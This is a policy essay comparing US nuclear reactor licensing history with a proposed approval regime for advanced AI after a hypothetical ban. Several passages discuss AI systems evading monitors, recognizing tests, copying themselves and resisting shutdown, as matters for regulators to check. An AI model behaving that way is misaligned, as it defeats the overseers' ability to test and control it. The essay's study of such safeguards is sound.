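The longer term moved the AP1000's expiry to 2046. Companies may normally apply for renewal only in the last three years before expiry, but Westinghouse applied in April 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) reports that the NRC waived the timing requirement because waiting until 2043 could make future license applications less efficient. The new version of the design used the as-built Vogtle 3 and 4 as its reference, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (2026).

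In October the NRC announced that it had renewed the AP1000 design certification through 2066. *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* explains that future applicants could cite the updated design instead of seeking approval again for changes the NRC had already evaluated at Vogtle. EconoTimes reported that the NRC withdrew the renewal rule on December 4.

With this update, Westinghouse sought certification for a plant that people had already built and run. The National Academies suggest that designers do this deliberately by licensing a demonstration plant under Part 50, correcting the problems found during construction, and only then seeking certification. Larkfield, as the first AI applicant after a ban, could not benefit from an earlier applicant's experience in this way, though a second applicant might benefit from Larkfield's.

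### What the regulator would be approving

A nuclear regulator approves a reactor's design, but a regulator certifying Larkfield could approve the training recipe, the finished weights, or the weights together with the tools and permissions the system uses.

The training recipe is the closest counterpart to a reactor blueprint. It specifies the architecture, data, rewards and amount of computing before training starts. But a blueprint largely determines how a reactor behaves. Known physics relates the size of a pipe to the flow of water through it, so two plants built from the same drawings should respond to a broken pipe in nearly the same way.

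A regulator could not predict a model's behavior from its training recipe. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different weights. Engineers can fix those random choices and, with enough care, get the same weights twice. Even then, nobody could tell from the recipe how the model would treat its overseers without training it and observing it.

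The nuclear procedure fails here because it depends on answering the main safety questions while the design is still on paper. Approval before training can settle whether Larkfield's safeguards are good enough to contain a bad result, but not whether the result will be bad, which would be the most important question for AI.

The difference shows up in the ITAAC that Larkfield could write. One commitment might be that the training computers cannot reach the internet. An inspector would trace every cable leaving the building and try to send data out from machines the inspector chose. The criterion would be that no data arrived. This check would be nearly as good as the one for the plate at Vogtle.

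Another commitment might be that the trained system does not try to evade its monitor. Larkfield would give the system 3,000 opportunities to do so, and the criterion would be no attempts. This item has the same form, but reviewers could not establish beforehand that passing the test means the system is safe, because the system might recognize that it was being tested.

Approving the finished weights would let the regulator examine the actual model, but much of the danger depends on how the model is deployed. The same model could answer questions in a text window or run a laboratory with a budget and a thousand copies of itself.

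Any approval for use should therefore cover the complete system. It would identify the weights and list the standing instructions, tools, accounts, spending limits, monitor and maximum number of copies. Larkfield would still need the earlier approval of its recipe, but that approval would permit only the training run. It should not create a presumption that the regulator will let the company use the resulting model.

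### Exact copies

AI has one large advantage over reactors here, because a computer can exactly copy a model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Vogtle 3 and 4 share a design, but the NRC still had to inspect both, because two crews can pour the same wall differently. A computer can also calculate a short fingerprint of the weights file, called a cryptographic hash, which for practical purposes will differ if anyone changes even one number.

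A regulator could therefore confirm in minutes that a copy is the model it tested, without relying on tolerances or sampling. Weights also do not rust or crack, as reactor parts can. If one copy turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the regulator would know at once that every other copy had it too.

The fingerprint only identifies a file, so the regulator also needs to confirm that the computers are running that file. This requires trusted hardware that checks the weights as it loads them, and inspectors who can enter the data center. The check would also have to continue indefinitely. A reactor's ITAAC generally expire once the NRC has made its finding, which is sensible because a reactor can't be replaced quickly. Larkfield could replace its model in minutes, so the hardware should check the fingerprint every time the system starts.

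An exact match also does not show whether the approved model was safe, which the regulator still has to judge. It only rules out faulty construction, which was never the main difficulty with AI.

### Which updates reopen the approval

Software companies update their products constantly, and an approval that forbade every change would stop Larkfield from fixing security holes. The AP1000's tiers offer a way to sort changes by what they affect.

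| Change | What it affects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix to the surrounding software | Neither the weights nor what the system can reach | Larkfield records it and reports it afterward |
| New standing instructions for an approved task | Behavior, with the same weights | Larkfield repeats an agreed set of tests first |
| A new tool, account or spending limit | What the system can do | The regulator approves it first |
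| More copies working together | The scale and kind of harm possible | The regulator approves it first |
| Any further training, however brief | The weights themselves | The regulator approves it after new tests of the whole system |
| A new training method or a much larger run | Everything | Larkfield files a new application |

Further training belongs near the bottom because the amount of training doesn't reliably predict its effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had looked good in most of the company's tests. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

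The system's memory is harder to classify. Larkfield wants it to carry out projects lasting months, so it would have to keep notes, which would influence what it did next. After six months, the system could behave quite differently from the one the regulator tested, even if its weights still matched their fingerprint exactly. The approval could limit what the system may store, require Larkfield to erase the notes between projects, and let inspectors read them. Each restriction would make the system less useful, but the restrictions are worth accepting until somebody has a better way to tell when accumulated notes have changed its behavior.

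Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rules allow an update if it raises the rate of some misbehavior by no more than 10 percent. After 20 such updates, the rate could be nearly seven times the original (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7). Larkfield should therefore compare every new version with the one the regulator first approved, not with the previous version.

### Reopening and expiry

Issue finality would suit some parts of Larkfield's approval. Once inspectors had accepted the walls and power switches of its data center, the company could reasonably expect not to argue about them again for every new model. Findings about the system's behavior should get much less protection, because the methods for studying it are immature. If researchers invented a better test for deception, the regulator should be able to require it immediately and judge the system by the result. Under the NRC's compliance ground,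 however, Larkfield could insist on the standards that applied when it received approval.

The burden of proof should stay with Larkfield at this stage too. A serious incident or an unexplained test result should suspend the approval until Larkfield accounts for it. Suspensions would be expensive for the company, and some would prove unnecessary. But a reactor owner can rely on the finality of a certification partly because the NRC understood the design when it certified it, and Larkfield's regulator could not claim to understand Larkfield's system that well.

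Expiry would also have to do more than it does for reactors, by ending permission to run the system. A term of 40 years would be far too long, and even one year might be. A model whose weights have not changed can still be more dangerous in its second year than in its first, because people build better tools around it, discover instructions that defeat its safeguards, and connect it to other systems.

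### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these powers depend on Larkfield controlling every copy of the system. If the weights stay on its own guarded computers, a regulator can order the company to switch the system off or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The order would work only if the system had not already copied itself elsewhere.

If Larkfield published the weights, the order would be useless. Anyone could download the file and run it on their own machines, and neither a revised license nor an expiry date would stop anyone who ignored them. They could also remove the monitor and retrain the model to drop its safeguards. The NRC never has to consider this possibility, because nobody can copy a plant like Vogtle the way they can copy a file.

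Theft would have the same result. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. If Larkfield's weights filled 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes, probably before the regulator could respond to the first alarm. Larkfield could limit outgoing data, which would slow the theft considerably, and encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could run them. Both measures are worth requiring, but neither would recover a copy that got past them.

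Security would have to be in place before training starts, because a partly trained model is already worth stealing. Publishing the weights should require separate approval, under a stricter standard than any other stage. The regulator would have to be satisfied with every use anyone might later make of the model, including uses nobody had yet thought of, and could not correct a mistake. It is hard to imagine the kind of system the ban covered meeting that standard.

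## How US reactor licensing was halted and restarted

Larkfield could not apply for any of these approvals until somebody lifted the ban, and certification has no procedure for lifting one. The halts in US reactor licensing are closer precedents. Federal licensing has stopped or slowed sharply three times, and the NRC kept one undamaged reactor shut for about six years. Several states have also banned new reactors until there is a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste.

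### A court ruling in 1971

The first slowdown began with a lawsuit over a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had until recently considered only radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). Its new rules let hearing boards ignore environmental issues that nobody raised, and let the agency accept other regulators' standards on matters such as water pollution.

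The federal appeals court in Washington rejected those rules on July 23, 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the court that the AEC itself had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, and could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to argue about the environment.

The AEC could not lawfully license a plant until it had rewritten its rules and studied that plant under them, though the court did not order licensing to stop. The agency chose not to appeal and published new rules in September, but the studies took much longer. It still issued operating licenses for Surry 1 in Virginia and Turkey Point 3 in Florida during 1972, so Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* overstates the halt in saying that all licensing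 stopped for eighteen months.

The AEC judged for itself whether it had complied with the ruling, although opponents could sue again. The ruling specified what the AEC had to study but set no limit on the environmental harm a plant could do, so the AEC could satisfy the court by examining a harm carefully and then allowing it.

### From a thousand recommendations to a short list

After the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 on March 28, 1979, the NRC voluntarily stopped issuing licenses. According to its *Annual Report* (1981), it planned to resume once it had largely finished assessing the accident and had begun comprehensive improvements. In November 1979, the commissioners barred licensing boards from authorizing any new permit or license without a commission order.

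That condition was too vague to apply to a particular plant. Investigators had made more than a thousand recommendations, and nobody had said which of them a new plant must satisfy. According to the NRC's *TMI-Related Requirements for New Operating Licenses*, the staff then listed the actions that were necessary, well enough understood to impose, and likely to improve safety significantly. In January 1980 the list had about 50 items.

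The ACRS worried that without clearer priorities the NRC and the utilities would lose sight of the most important items on the list. The commissioners wanted to hear from people who ran reactors, so NRC teams visited four plants waiting for licenses and four already running, and asked whether any item might make a plant less safe. The teams concluded that no single item would, but that the whole list could distract engineers from routine safety work. The staff eventually postponed twelve items, some because they weren't defined well enough, and added two from an investigation that reported in late January.

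On February 7 the commissioners approved the list as necessary but not sufficient for full-power licenses. On February 29, 11 months after the accident, they ended the pause by letting Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee load fuel and run at low power. A reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains few fission products, so the commissioners could take this step before they had settled the full list. In March the ACRS found the list a satisfactory basis for resuming licensing, subject to its comments on 13 areas. The commissioners approved a final version in May, and North Anna 2 in Virginia received the first full-power license in August.

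The investigators had made it easier to resume licensing by broadly agreeing on what caused the accident and where plants needed to improve. They differed mainly over how much improvement to require. None of the major investigations answered what the NRC considered the basic question in safety regulation, "How safe is safe enough?" The NRC resumed licensing without an answer, six years before it settled its safety goals.

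Licensing recovered slowly after the pause ended. In 1981 about 11 nearly complete plants still had no license, partly because the NRC had moved many of its staff to safety reviews, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). A new AI agency could have a worse backlog after a long ban, because it might have no experienced reviewers.

### Six years for one reactor

Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the wrecked reactor, was shut down for refueling when the accident happened. In July 1979 the NRC ordered its owner to keep it shut. The NRC's *Order and Notice of Hearing*, issued that August, set the conditions for restarting it. It listed eight short-term actions, including making the emergency water supply more reliable, retraining and re-examining every operator, and isolating the plant's systems from those of the damaged unit. The owner also had to show that its managers were capable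 of running the plant.

Under the order, a licensing board would hear evidence and decide whether the listed actions were necessary and sufficient, and the NRC's staff would certify that the company had completed them. The commissioners would then have 35 days to decide whether the plant must stay shut. A tentative schedule allowed the board 335 days to reach its decision.

The commissioners did not vote until May 29, 1985. By then the board had sat for more than 155 days and heard from 13 parties, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985). In December 1981, it had ruled in favor of restart on equipment and emergency planning, provided the company corrected various deficiencies. Damaged steam generator tubes caused some of the later delay, but the question about the managers caused much of it.

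In 1981 the NRC learned that operators had cheated on their licensing exams. It also investigated claims that workers at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident, and the company was convicted after a plea agreement. In 1984 the NRC's staff wrote that it would probably have opposed the restart if it had known about this pattern of conduct earlier, but it found the company's current organization acceptable.

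When the commissioners voted four to one for restart, two issues were still open. One was whether the operators' training was adequate, which the board had decided in the company's favor but an appeal board was still reviewing. The other was whether the company's president had done anything wrong in a 1979 message to a congressman about the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC had committed to waiting for a favorable decision on every issue. The majority replied that the law required the NRC to lift a shutdown order once it had resolved the concerns behind the order, even if a minor issue remained.

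James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, accused his colleagues of judging each of the company's failures in isolation and refusing to see a pattern. His criticism applies to any list of conditions. A developer like Larkfield could plausibly explain away each of ten lapses, even if the ten together showed that nobody should trust it with a dangerous system.

Many people nearby opposed the restart regardless of the evidence about the managers. In May 1982, most voters in three local counties rejected it in nonbinding referendums. Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators asked the NRC to postpone its decision, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985). The NRC answered that it was "not a legislative body" and had to base its decision on whether the plant met its requirements. The Supreme Court had ruled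 in 1983 that environmental law did not require the NRC to consider the psychological harm that fear of another accident might cause.

Opponents then won a court stay, but the Supreme Court lifted it on October 2, 1985, and the reactor started the next day. Because it had been idle for so long, the NRC required the company to raise power in steps and pause at set levels. NRC staff had approved the schedule by early June (Dircks, 1985, *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart*).

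The law on shutdown orders favored the company because it already held an operating license, which the NRC had only suspended. Larkfield would have no license to restore. If legislators framed an AI ban as a temporary suspension, developers could argue that it must end as soon as the original worries faded. The ban should instead state that it continues until a named body finds that its conditions have been met.

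### A two-year wait over spent fuel

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States has no permanent place to put it. For decades the NRC relied on a general finding, known as waste confidence, that a repository would be available when necessary and that fuel could be stored safely until then. The finding let the NRC license reactors without studying long-term storage at each site, as the agency explained in 2012.

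In June of that year the appeals court that had decided *Calvert Cliffs* struck the finding down, partly because the NRC had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. On August 7 the NRC announced that it would issue no license that depended on the finding until it had addressed the ruling. The commissioners voted five to zero, and no license decisions were imminent, according to Power Magazine.

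The order stopped only the last step of licensing. Staff reviews continued, as did hearings on other subjects. An NRC staff paper reported 11 applications for license renewal, covering 19 reactors, and 10 for combined licenses. It gave September 5, 2014, as the deadline for a new rule. The commissioners approved the rule on August 26, 2014, and ended the suspension.

The country still had no repository, but the NRC was able to end this halt within about two years because the court had asked for a better analysis of the waste problem, not a solution. The NRC's own staff could write that analysis, which covered the effects of storing spent fuel for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century after that, and indefinitely. An appeals court upheld the new rule in 2016.

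### States that wait for a repository

A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The law does not require a working repository. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to reject it.

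In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld this ban. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the NRC but lets states decide whether a power plant makes economic sense. The court accepted California's argument that plants with nowhere to send their waste could become unpredictably expensive.

California's condition for building new reactors is clear, and the state's energy commission decides whether it has been met. The commission concluded in 1978 that it had not, and has never found otherwise. Neither California nor a company that wants to build there can do much to change this, because the federal government is responsible for nuclear waste disposal. It chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for a repository in 1987 and abandoned the project around 2010.

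Other states passed similar laws but later repealed or loosened them without waiting for a permanent way to dispose of waste. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022. Kentucky changed its law in 2017 to require a plan for storing a plant's waste instead of a means of permanent disposal. A 1987 Illinois law banned new plants unless a state official found that the federal government had approved a disposal method, or legislators approved the specific plant. Illinois legislators allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts in 2023, and a law signed in January 2026 ended the ban on larger ones.

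Legislators in these states had decided that they wanted the option of nuclear power more than they wanted to wait, though none of the states had found that the waste problem was solved. At the start of 2026, California and several other states still had their bans. Minnesota's 1994 ban sets no condition for lifting it, so only the legislature can end it.

Repealing a state ban carried little immediate danger, because a company still needed a license from the NRC before it could build a reactor. If legislators repealed an AI ban, a developer might be free to start training the next day. The law that creates the ban should therefore also create the approval procedure, so that the procedure stays in force if the ban is repealed.

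| Halt | Who imposed it | Condition for ending it | Who decided, and on what evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs, 1971 | An appeals court, indirectly | New rules and an environmental study of each plant | The AEC, from its own studies | Perhaps 18 months of slow licensing |
| Pause after Three Mile Island, 1979 | The NRC | An assessment of the accident, then a list of fixes | The commissioners, from investigations, plant visits and staff reviews | 11 months to a low-power license, 17 to full power |
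| Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 | The NRC | Eight short-term actions | The commissioners, from hearings and staff certification | Nearly six years to the vote |
| Spent fuel, 2012 | The NRC, after a court ruling | A new analysis of long-term storage | The commissioners, from an environmental study | Two years |
| California, 1976 | The state legislature | A proven, federally approved way to dispose of waste | The state energy commission, subject to a legislative veto | Still unmet after 50 years |
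| Illinois, 1987 | The state legislature | Federal approval of a disposal method, or a new law | Legislators, without a finding about waste | 36 years for small reactors, 38 for all |

### What made a condition decidable

A named decision-maker and a written finding were useful in every federal case, because everyone knew whose decision to wait for and opponents had a document they could challenge in court. But California's law has both, so they cannot explain why some halts ended and others did not.

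The halts that ended soonest had conditions that the people seeking a restart could meet themselves. Utilities could retrain operators and install equipment, and the NRC could write an environmental study. But a California utility could not produce the federal decision about waste that the state's halt depended on. An AI ban that ended only when every major power had signed a treaty would have the same weakness, though legislators might accept that if they thought the danger required a treaty.

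The list also had to stop growing. The NRC could close its list in 1980 because it was willing to postpone vague or less urgent items. At Unit 1, the equipment items were finite, but the management item stayed open because new evidence about the company's honesty kept arriving. The NRC was right to investigate operators who cheated on safety exams, and character should remain part of such reviews, but legislators could reduce the delay by stating beforehand what kind of discovery would reopen a settled question and who would decide whether a discovery qualifies.

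These features make a condition easier to judge, but they do not make it a good test of safety. The 2012 suspension ended with the waste still in temporary storage. Utilities could have completed every item on the 1980 list and still had an accident from a cause no investigator had considered. If a legislature writes a condition into an AI ban that is modest enough to meet, it may leave the main danger in place, while a condition that would establish safety may be impossible to meet. The state bans suggest that legislators eventually repeal the stricter kind without having learned anything new about the danger.

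### Scientific consensus as a condition

By these standards, the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a condition, "broad scientific consensus" on safety, that cannot be clearly judged as met or unmet. The statement does not say who would decide or list what must be fixed, and a developer could not meet the condition by completing any particular piece of work.

A survey would not settle the matter. Suppose the law named 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 of them replied, and 270 of those agreed that the technology was safe. Supporters would report 90 percent agreement, but the true share among all 1,000 could be from 27 to 97 percent, depending on what the other 700 thought. The result would also depend on who counted as qualified, which both sides would dispute for as long as the ban lasted.

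Scientists do sometimes formally assess the state of knowledge. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, publishes findings with stated levels of confidence, and governments approve its summaries line by line. But the panel mostly answers specific questions, such as how much the planet has warmed, and the statement's condition is much broader.

Legislators could break the condition into questions that experts can answer. They might ask a national science academy to report in writing on whether:

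- inspectors had shut down the most capable legal systems while those systems were trying to prevent it
- independent teams had found hidden goals that other researchers had deliberately trained into test models, at a success rate fixed beforehand
- forecasts made before training had correctly predicted the behavior of a set number of successive models
- anyone had found a training method that reliably produced systems without dangerous aims, and outside groups had reproduced the result

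The academy would have to answer yes or no to each question and publish its reasons. Researchers could learn from a no what to work on next, which they could not learn from a general lack of consensus. The fourth question is by far the hardest, and legislators would face constant pressure to drop it. If they did, the remaining questions would mostly be about containing and inspecting a dangerous system, and the academy could answer yes to all of them without anyone knowing how to build a safe one.

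This list should exclude questions about a particular company's honesty. The NRC had to consider them at Unit 1 because it was deciding about one plant and one owner. A decision to lift a ban covers every developer, including some that do not exist yet, so the regulator can wait to judge whether Larkfield's managers are trustworthy until it reviews Larkfield's own application.

The statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in", is easier to turn into a clear test, because people can vote. In 1980 Oregon's voters barred new nuclear plants until a federally licensed repository exists and the state's voters approve the plant. In 1978 Montana's voters had given themselves a similar power to approve plants. The United States has no national referendum, so the nearest equivalent for AI would be a vote in Congress, perhaps by more than a simple majority. Even that would offer limited protection,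 since a later Congress could repeal the requirement by an ordinary vote, much as Montana's legislature removed its voters' power in 2021.

### Evidence from reactors that kept running

Most American reactors kept running through each of these halts. At the end of 1980 the United States had 68 reactors licensed to operate, and the NRC's teams could visit some of them to ask whether a proposed fix would work. Investigators could also examine a wrecked reactor and interview operators. Three Mile Island Unit 1 had run for more than four years before the shutdown. In 2012 the NRC had decades of experience with stored fuel.

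An effective ban on general autonomous AI would stop the systems from operating, as well as stopping approvals. Researchers could study records of any systems that developers had built before the ban, experiment on weaker legal models, and perhaps use results from an exempt government laboratory. These would help answer the academy's questions, but they would not provide new experience of a banned system in ordinary use.

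The NRC could write a list of fixes in 1980 because it had learned from an accident what to fix. If legislators banned AI after a disaster, investigators could draw up a similar list. If they acted on a warning instead, there would be no accident to investigate, and the list would have to come from research on AI systems that the ban still allowed. Legislators would need to fund that research from the start if they wanted to be able to lift the ban.

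## Too strict or too lenient: pressures on the certifying agency

Lifting an AI ban would change little if the agency reviewing applications never approved any. Many supporters of nuclear power believe the NRC has effectively banned new reactors since the 1970s. Other critics believe it gives way to politicians and companies who want reactors built quickly. An AI regulator would face both complaints, probably at the same time.

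### The claim that licensing killed nuclear power

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump complained that the NRC is too strict. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), counts 133 completed reactors whose construction the government authorized between 1954 and 1978. The NRC has authorized far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order also objects that the NRC bills applicants by the hour, with long reviews that "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development".

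Billing applicants by the hour gives the NRC little financial reason to prolong a review, because the extra fees don't increase its budget. Congress sets that budget and makes the agency recover most of it from the industry. If the NRC bills one applicant for more hours, it needs less from the annual fees that all reactor owners pay.

The complaint that the agency is too cautious is more serious. Officials who approve a reactor that later melts down can expect hearings and ruined careers, but they can expect no penalty for refusing a safe one, even if a coal plant runs in its place and its smoke kills people whose deaths nobody will trace to the refusal. An agency with these incentives will tend to keep asking for more analysis.

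But the timing suggests that the NRC was not the only reason construction stopped. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. A utility that expected 7 percent growth would plan for twice the demand in ten years (1.07^10 ≈ 2). At 2.5 percent, it would plan for only 28 percent more. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 to 1978, and they sought no new ones for almost three decades after that.

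Reactors had also become much more expensive, partly because of regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from things other than the reactor's hardware, such as supervising workers, though some of the extra supervision was needed to satisfy NRC rules. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that construction costs in South Korea had fallen over several decades, so rising costs are not inevitable. But South Korea also built similar plants repeatedly, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from lighter regulation and how much from practice.

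The second wave of applications is a better test. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) reports that the NRC has approved 8 of 20 applications under the licensing process it created in 1989. Companies suspended or dropped all the approved projects except Vogtle because of cost or other factors. The price of natural gas, the main competitor, fell from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

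The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Review fees like NuScale's, about $60 million, would be 0.2 percent of that. Rules can raise costs far more than fees do by requiring thicker walls, duplicate equipment and more paperwork. The rules may also have discouraged some companies from applying, and those companies would not appear in a count of approvals. Licensing probably made American reactors more expensive, but the NRC approved several reactors that their owners then chose not to finish.

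### The same argument against AI licensing

The precautionary principle holds that a new technology must be shown to be harmless before it is used. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that it was invented to stop nuclear power. He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake made in his lifetime and warned that slowing AI would also cause deaths. In another essay that year, he argued that licensing would protect a cartel of established AI companies from competition.

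The mixed causes of nuclear power's decline weaken the historical part of this argument. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, since Larkfield could apply again the next year. Still, refusal would delay any benefits. Suppose that approving Larkfield's system a year sooner would save a million lives if it were safe and kill all 8 billion people if it were not. Counting only those lives, approval would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 in 8,000. Stuart Russell's limit is far lower than this, so the benefits matter when legislators choose a limit. But many AI researchers expect a far higher risk, and the benefits alone would not persuade a regulator who shared their estimates.

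An overcautious AI regulator would be hard to tell from a sensible one. If it had approved nothing in ten years, it might be too cautious, or no applicant might have had a convincing case. Critics of the NRC can point to reactors that have run safely for decades, but critics of the AI regulator would have no comparable systems to point to unless some other country had allowed them.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

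The second complaint is older than the NRC. *Fission for Algorithms*, by Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces part of the history. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when its first priority was weapons. After Congress brought private companies into nuclear power in 1954, the AEC had to both help the new industry grow and decide whether its reactors were safe.

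Public unease about fallout from weapons tests spread to civilian reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the AEC commissioned two safety reports to restore the credibility of nuclear power. One became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Even if its analysts were honest, the public had good reason to doubt a reassuring estimate from an agency that needed reassuring results.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving licensing to the new NRC and research and development to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After that, no single agency had to both promote reactors and judge their safety. The president still nominated the NRC's commissioners and Congress still approved its budget, so the NRC was not fully independent.

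### A wider mission and an 18-month limit

Congress partly reversed that separation with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The argument for the change is that people are worse off when a safe reactor is delayed or never built, and an agency that considers only accidents will ignore that loss. The word "unnecessarily" still lets the NRC impose any limit that safety requires.

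Executive Order 14300 went further, stating that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also requires the agency to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits when it licenses reactors. This resembles the AEC's double role, although the NRC does not develop reactors itself.

President Trump's 2025 executive order directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, and any application to keep an old one running within a year. Caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines, which the NRC may suspend only if the applicant is at fault. The order also directs the NRC to reorganize and cut staff, although some teams may grow, including those that license new reactors. Its goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to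 400 by 2050. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) presents the changes as a way to support the domestic industry and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

Deadlines let investors plan and force managers to decide which questions matter, but they may also end a review before reviewers find a problem. An 18-month review of NuScale's first design would have ended in 2018, well before the ACRS raised the boron problem in March 2020. The committee might have found it sooner on a shorter schedule, but NuScale was still finishing tests and changing the design in those years. A fixed deadline works best when the design is complete, and the order does not let the NRC pause the deadline for a difficult discovery unless the applicant has failed in some way.

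The NRC struggled to meet the order's deadlines. Proposals for a complete rewrite of its regulations were due in February 2026, and final rules were due in November. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* shows that the agency was still issuing proposals that summer and had nearly finished issuing them by early September. Other changes under the order narrowed the ACRS's work and sped up contested hearings.

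### How much a small dose matters

The order also criticizes the NRC's reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Under this model no dose is free of risk, so regulators also ask plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit. According to the order, the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to irrational requirements, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature.

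Suppose 10 million people each receive 0.1 millisievert, roughly the dose from a chest X-ray. At a commonly used risk of 5 percent per sievert, the linear model predicts 50 cancer deaths, while a model with a safe threshold above that dose predicts none. Direct observation cannot show which model is right, because no study could detect 50 extra deaths among the roughly 2 million people in the group who would die of cancer anyway.

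Critics of the linear model point to weak evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts and to the body's ability to repair DNA. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the main international radiation bodies have considered this evidence and kept the model, and that the order offers no scientifically supported replacement. Their reply is a good reason not to discard the model quickly, but it does not show that every expensive reduction in a tiny dose is worthwhile. That depends on the meaning of "reasonably".

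An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a system added a very small risk for a very large number of people. If a company could persuade the government to treat risks below some level as zero, its safety case would improve without any change to the system.

### Part 53 and the July 2026 proposal

Part 53, the new licensing route, originated before the order, when a 2019 law required the NRC to write rules that could cover any kind of reactor. The NRC argues that applicants with new designs should not need exemptions from rules meant for water-cooled reactors. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), an NRC official expects approvals within 18 months and says application costs could fall by half or more. Some companies had called earlier drafts unusable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the agency had rushed the rule and said the rule removed friction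 from older ones written when engineers knew much less about reactors.

The rule also gives applicants more influence over how the NRC judges them. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants may propose their own measures of risk, and that PRA becomes central to decisions that used to follow fixed rules. A company no longer has to show that it can obtain the money to build and operate a plant, only that it "appears to be financially qualified". The rule also drops the term ALARA, but this may change little in practice because the NRC says its general radiation rules already cover the subject.

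This flexibility is useful for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt. But PRA totals are unreliable, and an applicant that both chooses the risk measure and calculates the result has two chances to make its design look safe.

The July 2026 proposal would carry the same approach into the older routes. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, it would let companies:

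- begin construction once the NRC accepts an application for review, subject to safety, security and environmental conditions
- depart from the general design criteria without an exemption
- change some methods of safety analysis without NRC review, if they have an acceptable program for checking their models
- put reactors in more densely populated areas when an assessment of the benefits and risks to society justifies it

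The NRC says that the changes draw on decades of experience and that its own technical experts examined them. It estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, or about $800 million if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year. It planned to give the public 45 days to comment on 553 pages.

Early construction poses no radiation risk, but it is open to the objection critics made about Fermi 1, that money already spent puts pressure on the regulator. Under the same rule, Larkfield could start buying computers as soon as the regulator accepted its application for review, but it should not be able to start training at that point.

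The change to siting affects the kind of decision the NRC makes. Its safety goals don't account for the value of the electricity a reactor produces. If the NRC has to decide whether a reactor's benefits justify putting it near more people, its engineers will be making a political judgment.

### Who can fire a commissioner

NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and the president may legally remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Hanson's term ran through 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). The dismissal email gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that a White House spokeswoman said organizations work better "when leaders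 are rowing in the same direction". No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

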